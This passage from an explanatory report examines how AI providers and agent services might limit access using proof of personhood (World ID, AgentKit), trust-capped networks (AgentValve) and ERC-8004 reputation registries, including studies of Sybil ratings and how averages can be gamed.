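| Biometrics | People can't easily grow new irises or fingerprints | People far from a scanner, or unwilling to use one | Pay strangers to enrol, or corrupt a scanner's operator |
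| Social graph (who vouches for whom) | Honest members vouch for few strangers | Newcomers and people with few contacts | Befriend or bribe members |
| Deposit or fee | Each identity costs money | People who can't afford it | Pay |

Government documents suit restricted models best, because the provider usually needs to know who the user is anyway. For a free chatbot, they reveal far more than the provider needs. Remote checks are also getting weaker as AI gets better at faking faces and documents.

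A blockchain registry can use government identifiers without publishing them. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which an issuer signs a credential containing a unique identifier, such as a national ID number. Anyone could guess the identifier behind a plain hash, so the user sends a disguised version of it to a group of servers that each hold part of a secret key. The user's software computes a tag from their replies that is always the same for that identifier, and a smart contract rejects any tag it has already recorded.

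One enrolment used 615,000 units of gas and took about 65 seconds of computing on a desktop machine. At the example prices used earlier, the gas would cost $1.85 when Ethereum is quiet and $92 when it is busy. The one-per-person guarantee depends on the issuer. If a country gives people a new number when they renew a passport, they can enrol again. The servers' key also has to stay the same, since a new key would give everyone a new tag. The tags hide people's identities from the public, but an issuer could find out who had enrolled by testing its own list of numbers.

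### One credential per person, without a trail

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out two requirements for proving that a user is a real person:

- An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.
- The holder appears to each service under a different pseudonym. The issuer can't trace what she does, and services can't connect her pseudonyms, even if they all pool their records.

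Ruth's zero-knowledge proof made her visits look unrelated, so the provider could not count them. The combination solves this by giving her one lasting pseudonym at each provider. She stays anonymous, but the provider can limit her to 200 requests and keep her out after a ban.

However, the ban works only at that provider. If Ruth misuses one company's model, a second company can't tell that she is the same person when she enrolls there, so she gets twenty chances in a registry with twenty providers. Providers can share bans only by giving up some of their users' privacy. That may be worthwhile for models that write attack code, but it isn't for a homework helper.

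Adler and colleagues don't favour a particular kind of evidence. A government could issue a credential to every holder of a tax number, for example, while another issuer used biometrics. They want several issuers so that people have a choice and no single issuer has too much power. But if five issuers each give Ruth a credential and don't check with one another, her limit rises from 200 requests to 1,000, which is still far better than no limit.

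### How World ID works

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the best-known attempt to enrol every human once. It works like this:

1. A person visits an Orb, a device that photographs her irises. Software converts the pattern into a string of bits called an iris code.
2. World compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled and turns her away if one is too similar. It splits each code among several organisations, which make the comparison jointly so that none of them needs the whole code.
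3. An app on her phone creates her keys. A smart contract called WorldIDRegistry records a commitment, a number that fixes which keys belong to her account without naming her. Docs.rs' *world id primitives*, part of the documentation for World's software, shows that the contract arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, like the certificate logs described earlier.
4. When a service asks for proof, the app computes a zero-knowledge proof that she controls one of the accounts in the tree and that the account passed the Orb check. The service can't tell which account it is.
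5. The app also sends a one-time tag, or nullifier, for this service and purpose. The service stores the tag and refuses it if it appears again.

Step 2 gets harder as the system grows, because each new applicant's code has to differ from every code already enrolled. Suppose two strangers' codes match by accident once in ten billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly reject about one applicant in 550. With a billion enrolled, it would reject almost one in ten. World can require a closer match before rejecting anyone, but then more people will enrol twice.

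Access control depends mostly on the tag in step 5. World DAO's *Worldcoin protocol* explains that a person's tag is always the same within one context but differs between contexts. If the context is "open an account with this provider", Ruth can open only one account, and the provider can attach her quota and any ban to it.

IPTF, a privacy group within the Ethereum project, warns that too broad a context lets services link their users, while too narrow a context defeats the limit. In its example, a service that allows one session a day includes the date in the context, so each user gets one new tag every day. This enforces the daily limit, but if the provider bans Ruth's tag, she can return after midnight with a new one. The provider therefore also needs an account tag that doesn't change.

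The blockchain can't verify that each entry belongs to a real person. If World, or a criminal who had corrupted its enrolment system, added a million invented people, proofs made for those entries would pass. World is therefore a central authority in Douceur's sense, even though its records are on a public chain.

### Enrolment, regulators and rented accounts

World had verified nearly 18 million people by March 2026 and more than 18 million by October, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). Growth between those dates looks slow. The total is about 0.2% of the world's population, so an AI provider that accepted only World's verification would turn away almost everyone. The bank suite, launched in October, was World's first product for a particular industry, but no bank was among the named partners, according to Biometric Update's *World brings biometric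 proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

Regulators have repeatedly intervened against World. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt to its scanning in March 2024. Two months later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop because its collection of face and iris images was excessive. In December 2024, Bavaria's regulator ordered World to offer a deletion procedure that complied with European law. In 2025, Brazil barred World from paying people for scans, a Kenyan court ordered it to delete data collected there, and Thailand demanded that it delete the iris data of about 1.2 million people. Payment is a particular concern because someone who needs the money may not be consenting freely. Iris data also carries a lasting risk, since people can't replace an iris as they can a cryptographic key.

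World's supporters reply that it needs less information than an identity company that stores passport scans. Users don't have to give a name, and no organisation needs to hold a complete iris code. By default, the Orb sends the photographs to the user's phone and then deletes its own copies. These are good answers to the fear of a leaked database, but not to the complaint about payment.

People also began trading accounts early on. In May 2023, reports described sellers offering Chinese buyers World accounts verified by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, for about $30 or less. In 2024, police in Singapore investigated several people over buying and selling accounts. The iris check can't prevent this trade, since the person who enrols is real and has enrolled only once.

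World's main defence against rented or sold accounts is a face check, in which the phone compares a new selfie with the photograph taken at enrolment. A renter needs the owner's help each time a service asks for the check, which makes renting slower and more expensive but not impossible. Account recovery also discourages buyers, because the original owner may be able to take the account back.

The April 2026 version may have made renting easier in another way. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, an account can now work on several devices at once, so a seller could add the renter's phone and keep using his own. But World's software caps the number of keys on an account. More importantly, every renter of the same account produces the same tag at a given service, so a copier who wants 1,000 accounts there still has to find 1,000 people.

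### Counting people when agents are free to copy

Proof of personhood can't be applied directly to an agent. An operator can copy its agents at will, so giving each agent a free allowance would not limit an operator's total use. A service therefore has to count the principals behind the agents.

World released AgentKit for this purpose in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes it as a way for verified people to delegate their World ID to agents. It works with x402, a payment protocol for agents.

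Ruth first registers her agent's wallet in AgentBook, a smart contract on World's blockchain, World Chain. She approves the registration in her World app, and the contract links the wallet's address to an anonymous number that stands for her. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, requires her to have passed the Orb check.

*What is AgentKit?*, from the search service Exa, describes what happens when the agent then sends Exa a search without an API key. Exa's server replies that payment is required and includes a challenge, which the agent signs with the wallet's key. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook to find the number for the human behind it, and checks whether that human has any free searches left. If not, the agent has to pay.

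The free requests are allotted per human, not per agent, according to a copy of World's instructions on SkillsMP. If Ruth registers ten wallets, all ten draw on the same allowance. Someone who wants ten allowances must find ten people willing to register his wallets, and he probably won't bother for a few free searches worth pennies. The same check would protect a valuable model much less well, because the allowance could be worth more than he would have to pay those people.

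AgentBook gives up part of the privacy that World ID offers. Anyone can read the public contract and see which wallets share a number, so two services can find out that different agents work for the same person, even without knowing her name. A careful user would want to keep her work and private agents separate, but AgentBook relies on the link between them for its per-person count.

AgentKit also doesn't record what Ruth has allowed an agent to do or whether she can supervise it well. A service still needs the limited grants described earlier for that.

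### Limiting the trust that reaches impostors

Another approach lets people create as many identities as they like but limits what those identities can gain. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) presents such a system for markets in which agents buy services from strangers. More than 550,000 agent identities had been registered in blockchain-based markets by October 2026, and fake reviews already make many of their reputations unreliable.

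In AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it knows. A payment can go ahead only if a chain of trust from the buyer to the seller has enough trust remaining to cover it. Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest seller up to $10, and the seller creates four more identities, which all declare $1,000 of trust in one another. Honest buyers still risk at most $20 in total, because every chain to the new identities must pass through one of the two $10 links.

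When Ruth's agent pays $6 over a $10 link, the smart contract reserves $6 of the trust, leaving $4 for others. The $6 becomes available again if she is satisfied, but is permanently lost if she complains. A blockchain is well suited to resolving conflicts such as two buyers trying to use the same $10 at once.

A dishonest buyer could abuse the complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve therefore requires the buyer to first pay honest sellers and leave favourable feedback, and it limits the length of each chain. If a chain can have at most H links, each dollar the buyer pays to honest sellers lets him destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents. With a maximum of four links, $100 of payments can destroy up to $300 of trust.

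In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype using a network derived from Ethereum transactions and artificial attacks. With up to 10,000 fake identities, honest buyers' possible losses stayed within the calculated limit. Attacks designed to destroy trust reached the theoretical maximum, so designers should plan for the worst case. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is acceptable for a $50 job but too much for a one-cent search.

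The limit holds only if honest agents are careful about whom they trust. AgentValve also starts with a set of "TrustRoots", agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and a new seller can pay a fee to get its first trust from one of them. Someone has to choose the TrustRoots, so the system still has an authority at the start. But it doesn't have to inspect every newcomer, and the harm from a mistake is a known sum of money.

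### A company with 5,000 legitimate agents

Suppose Calder grows to 5,000 agents, all doing honest work for its 200 researchers. The agents buy searches from a service that gives each human 100 free ones a month, and they sell small scanning jobs to other companies' agents.

With AgentKit, if Calder's head of security registers all 5,000 wallets, they share 100 free searches and Calder pays for the rest, which is reasonable because a company this size can afford it. The arrangement is worse if the service uses the same number for bans, because one faulty agent could get the other 4,999 blocked, along with the head of security's personal agents.

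Calder could ask each researcher to register 25 agents instead. The company would get 20,000 free searches, and a ban would stop only 25 agents. But counting humans is the wrong measure for a company. When a researcher resigned, her identity would stay attached to Calder's agents until someone moved them, and the search service could not distinguish Calder from a fraudster who had rented 200 identities.

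AgentValve handles the size of Calder's workforce better, because adding agents doesn't raise the total value of unconfirmed jobs they can have. If customers extend $50,000 of trust to one main Calder agent, which passes it on to the 5,000 that do the scanning, those agents can together have $50,000 of unconfirmed jobs at any time. If customers take two days to confirm a job, Calder can sell about $25,000 of work a day. A new firm with equally good agents would have to start with far less trust and build it up through sales.

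Neither system determines whether Calder should have access to a restricted model. The AI provider should vet the company to decide that, sign a contract with it and set one quota for all its agents.

A company can also enroll many times by setting up shell companies. Anthropic found that MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself and used it to run a proxy service for American models. A provider therefore shouldn't give every registered company the same automatic allowance. For ordinary models, it could set the allowance in proportion to a refundable deposit, so that ten shell companies depositing $2,000 each would get no more in total than one company depositing $20,000.

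## Using an agent's track record to decide access

Vetting and deposits provide little information about how an agent has behaved since it started work. A service could instead admit agents whose earlier customers were satisfied. When BNB Smart Chain adopted the agent standard ERC-8004 in February 2026, The Merkle's *BNB Chain Deploys ERC-8004 To Power The AI Agent Economy* described applications that would accept tasks only from reputable agents, give proven ones more valuable roles and filter out malicious ones. This could help a student whose agent has done 500 jobs well but who has no employer like Calder to vouch for her.

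### What a usable score needs

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it:

- The ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest reviewers can't move the score very far.
- Each rating comes from a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
- Cheating costs more than it earns.

ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, a companion to the Identity Registry that lists agents, meets none of them in its present form.

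### How ERC-8004 stores feedback

Suppose Calder's agent 4127 scans a shop's server. To rate the work, the shop's software calls a function in the Reputation Registry's smart contract with the agent's number, a whole number v, a number of decimal places d and up to two tags that describe the measurement. The rating is v/10^d. For example, 9977 with two decimal places and the tag "uptime" means 99.77%. The contract accepts any v from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

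The shop can also link to a file with more detail, such as a proof of payment, but the contract doesn't check the file. The shop can later revoke its rating, which stays on the blockchain but is marked as revoked. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, for instance to report a refund or flag spam. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators.

A service can get a score by sending the contract a list of reviewers and an optional tag. The contract returns the plain average of those reviewers' unrevoked ratings, but keeps no official score.

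An earlier draft on Ethereum's standards site was stricter. It limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and required reviewers to have a signed authorisation from the agent. The authorisation requirement would have kept strangers from sabotaging an agent, but the draft acknowledged that an owner could still authorise fake customers.

ERC-8004 also includes a Validation Registry, in which outsiders check an agent's work instead of giving opinions about it. The agent's owner names a validator and links to the job's inputs and outputs, and the validator returns a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or check a zero-knowledge proof or hardware attestation.

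The official Validation Registry was still missing from the main networks in mid-2026. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks while the standard's working group finished the procedure for hardware attestation. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on the three blockchains they studied by May 13. In July, 0G Labs (2026), which runs another blockchain, described an official deployment there with only the other two registries. Companies can meanwhile offer validation on their own networks, and Nillion (2026) announced such a service in February.

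### What the registries contained

The three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied held 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings by May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
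| Ratings with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of giving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7%, had a valid registration file that declared a service. The number of working agents is probably lower, because the researchers counted services that agents declared, not ones that responded, although the study's abstract calls them live. When the commercial data service ASPERN contacted 2,579 computers that hosted agents, only 683 answered.

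Many of the remaining registrations were blank or copied. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file, and owners had created nearly half of these agents in batches of up to 182. A single description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Mass registration can be innocent, though. For example, an account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. A service should ignore how many agents an operator has registered when it judges the operator's record.

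Most agents also have no ratings. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewer by June 9, 2026, and that agents rarely rated one another. A reply to the study suggested that agents may evaluate one another privately, which blockchain data wouldn't show. That is plausible, but a service that relies on the registry would have no access to those evaluations.

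### Averages that mix units

Reviewers use the rating field for star ratings, response times, revenue and yes-or-no answers. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* shows how to store both a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 as 560. An agent with these two entries and a quality rating of 90 has an average of 403, and a slower response time would raise it.

Choosing a single tag doesn't ensure that the ratings use the same scale. Xiong and colleagues found that ratings on Ethereum tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or more, because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. For the tag "reachable", some reviewers entered yes or no, and others entered a number up to 65.

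An agent's scores on different blockchains were also barely correlated. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, and a range that narrow would hide much of any real relationship. Still, a service on Base would learn almost nothing about an agent from its BNB Smart Chain score.

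### Two formulas for moving an average

Suppose a service admits agents that average at least 90, and an agent has ten honest ratings that average 70. If the contract sets no useful limit on a rating, one fake is enough. Let n be the number of existing ratings, m their average, τ the target and x the fake rating. The new average is (nm + x)/(n + 1). Setting it equal to τ gives:

x = (n + 1)τ − nm = 11 × 90 − 10 × 70 = 290

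A long record offers little protection against a single extreme rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

If the service caps ratings at 100, the attacker needs several. After k fake ratings at the maximum, M, the average is (nm + kM)/(n + k), so the number needed, rounded up, is:

k = n(τ − m)/(M − τ) = 10 × 20/10 = 20

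Twenty ratings would cost about five cents on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum at the median prices in the study. Most real agents would need fewer. Among tags that seemed to use a hundred-point scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed one more rating of 100 to reach 90.

They recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed average, which leaves out the extremes. A median resists sabotage much better. If an agent has ten ratings of 95, one fake zero lowers its average to 86, but an attacker would need ten fake zeros to bring the median below 90. However, a median is worse against inflation in the original example. If all ten honest ratings are 70, eleven fake ratings of 100 raise the median to 100, while it would take twenty to raise the capped average to 90.

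Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a fake rating with what agents on Base had earned. Among agents with at least one payment the researchers could attribute to them, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what a fake rating might earn. If a good score gave access to a restricted model, it could be worth thousands of dollars, but a fake rating would still cost less than a cent.

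### Evidence of real dealings

Almost none of the ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly accept. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This test misses reviewers who used free services or paid in other ways, but it also counts payments to any recipient, not just to the agent being rated.

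The researchers traced money to find reviewers under common control. A new blockchain account needs some of the blockchain's currency before it can pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers found the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on until they reached a starting account. They grouped reviewers who shared a starting account and flagged them. They didn't trace money through smart contracts, because many unrelated people may use the same contract.

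The rule could also flag honest users. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so two strangers who first funded their wallets from the same exchange could end up in one group. If Calder funded wallets for its 200 researchers, all 200 would look like one reviewer. A careful attacker could avoid being grouped by funding each wallet from a different source.

The behaviour of some groups is much stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never used again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that chain's total.

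Other results are less consistent with deliberate inflation. Among BNB Smart Chain agents that still had ratings after the researchers removed the flagged ones, the median score rose by 9.1 points, because the flagged reviewers had been lowering scores. Some of these reviewers may be automated testing services that use many wallets, although their ratings still aren't the opinions of independent customers. Inflation was more evident on Ethereum, where removing the flagged ratings cut the score of the median agent with a declared service by 15.9 points.

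On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that anyone can type false data into the payment field, but they also matched 669 of these 770 ratings to real payments. Reviewers may have copied other people's payments, operators may have paid their own agents, or the test may have flagged genuine customers. The figures in the table are therefore best treated as the share of reviewers that a service can't assume are independent, which may be larger than the share who cheated.

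Ratings were still concentrated among a few addresses after the study ended. By ASPERN's count in October 2026, ten addresses had written 42% of the 735,701 ratings, and about 81% of rated agents had just one reviewer.

### The designers' reply

ERC-8004's raw average was never meant to serve as a score. The first draft on Ethereum's site already said that most scoring was expected to happen off the blockchain, where specialised companies could use more sophisticated methods. The contract requires a list of reviewers for the same reason, and CryptoSlate notes that the specification warns of fake reviews if a service doesn't filter them. On this view, the registry publishes raw reviews in one format, and each marketplace or insurer decides how to interpret them.

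Some services already filter the data. An explorer run by Quicknode (2026), for example, counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 with approved tags. This filter would exclude the single rating of 290, but not twenty ratings of 100 from twenty new wallets.

The reply is a fair defence of the standard, but it leaves each service to do the hardest part, which is deciding which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues point out that off-chain scorers start with the same doubtful ratings, and that the expected system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet. A service could accept only reviewers it knows, but it would then be relying on a list of approved issuers, as it does with employers' credentials, and those reviewers could sign their statements without a blockchain.

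Filtering by reviewer also reduces reviewers' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that others must be able to identify the reviewers on the blockchain. A bank that rated Calder's scanning agent would publicly reveal whom it had hired to test its security.

### Repairs and their cost to newcomers

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes, but leave their effects on new agents for later research. These are the likely ones:

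| Proposed change | What it would improve | Likely cost to a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hide agents that fail a standard test of whether they are live | Directories full of placeholders | Small, but the agent must be running before customers can find it |
| Give each tag a fixed unit and range | Averages that mix units | Small, unless the agent does something that has no tag yet |
| Use a median or trimmed average, limit each reviewer's influence, and give more weight to scores with many proven reviewers | Extreme and repeated ratings (one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times) | A few excellent ratings count for little |
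| Require a payment or a confirmed task for each rating | Ratings from people who never used the agent | Free trials may earn no ratings |
| Make influence cost money, through a deposit or by weighting ratings by payments | Ratings that cost less than a cent | Small customers count for less and may not bother to rate |
| Limit influence per person or funding source instead of per address | Many wallets under one owner | Early customers from one company or exchange may count as one |

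Requiring payments would give limited protection, because an operator can pay its own agent and get most of the money back. If a marketplace keeps 5% of each payment, twenty fake jobs at $10 each cost only $10 in fees. Weighting ratings by payment volume makes cheating proportionally more expensive, but faking a $10,000 history still costs only $500.

Designers commonly reduce the scores of agents with short records. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed scoring layer for ERC-8004, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full weight only at 1,024 ratings. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, presents Cairn, a system in which agents rate data sources, services and tools and supply evidence. Cairn gives old ratings less weight and treats short records cautiously, using a statistical method called a Beta model.

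A simple Beta model starts each agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After s successes and f failures, the score is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). A newcomer that never fails scores 67% after one job and 90% after eight. But if every service requires 90%, the newcomer never gets those eight jobs. Services therefore have to give unrated agents some low-risk work, or instead accept a deposit or a credential from someone like Calder.

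### Problems that better arithmetic doesn't solve

An owner can sell an agent's identity along with its ratings. A service could ignore ratings from before the last transfer, but the registry would show no transfer if Calder held the agent's token in a smart account and sold control of that account. Under a separate draft standard on Ethereum's site, for declaring trust in blockchain names, whoever buys a name inherits the trust others have placed in it. The standard recommends short expiry dates to limit the damage.

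Bad actors can also abandon a poor record and register again. If newcomers start at 50, any operator whose agent has fallen below 50 gains by replacing it. Starting everyone at zero removes this incentive but gives honest newcomers the same score as proven cheats. TAP would make penalties permanent, but a penalty against one identity doesn't carry over to the operator's next one. Linking the record to a vetted company or to proof of personhood works better if forming a new company or paying to use someone else's identity is expensive enough to deter operators.

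A less obvious trick is to register many agents and keep the lucky ones. If 1,000 trading agents guess at random whether a price will rise, about one will probably be right ten times in a row. Its record is genuine but is not evidence of skill. A buyer would have to know about the other 999 to recognize this, which is another reason to keep records for operators as well as agents.

Finally, an agent's ratings, like tests of its behaviour, go out of date when its model changes, which can happen overnight. Gradually reducing the weight of old ratings is too slow to help. If a rating loses half its weight every 30 days, it still has about 98% of its weight after one day. A service can instead store the model's hash with each rating and start a new score when the hash changes, if it can reliably tell which model is running. Frequent updates would then keep good agents short of ratings, so the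 service might carry over part of the operator's record.

### Could reputation unlock dangerous capabilities?

A good record is useful evidence when the jobs are similar and each failure is affordable. Suppose an agent has completed 300 jobs without a failure. If its behaviour is steady and the jobs are independent, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. On a $50 job, the expected loss is then at most about 50 cents. If a failure could cause $10 million in damage, the expected loss could be as high as $100,000 a job, and the agent would need about 3 million jobs without a failure to bring that limit down to $10.

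Even that calculation assumes the agent isn't waiting for a better opportunity. A criminal can do 300 honest jobs, get paid for them, and use the resulting score to obtain attack code worth $1 million. The threat of losing his reputation deters him only if his future earnings from it are worth more than the attack.

The record may also cover the wrong kind of work. An agent that has booked flights perfectly for a year has had no chance to misuse a model that can break into banks. Validation wouldn't solve this problem even if the official registry were running. A validator who reran Ruth's attack code could confirm that it works, but not that she had permission to use it.

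The first draft of ERC-8004 proposed matching the strength of the check to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. Reputation is best suited to decisions with little at risk. For example, a search service could give well-rated agents a larger free allowance and lose very little if a rating was wrong. For restricted models, a poor record could prompt a review, but a provider should look at the evidence before blocking anyone, since a rival can buy a bad rating for a fraction of a cent.

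Providers have better evidence in their own logs, which strangers can't add to. If Ruth has used a model for six months, the provider knows what she asked for, under which authorisation, and whether anyone complained. Providers could also share signed reports of confirmed misuse, with a right of appeal, which would be more informative than an average of anonymous scores. Even a clean history should only speed up a review or raise a limit that Ruth already has, because anyone who steals her key also gets her history.

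Some developers who build on ERC-8004 keep reputation separate from permission in the same way. On Ethereum's developer forum, one describes a payment system that looks up an agent's identity and reputation in the registries but leaves the decision to rules that the owner controls and the agent can't bypass. Another proposes that agents put up a bond before each job and forfeit it to the customer if they fail. A $500 bond could repay a shop for a botched scan, but Ruth couldn't afford a bond large enough to cover an attack on a hospital.
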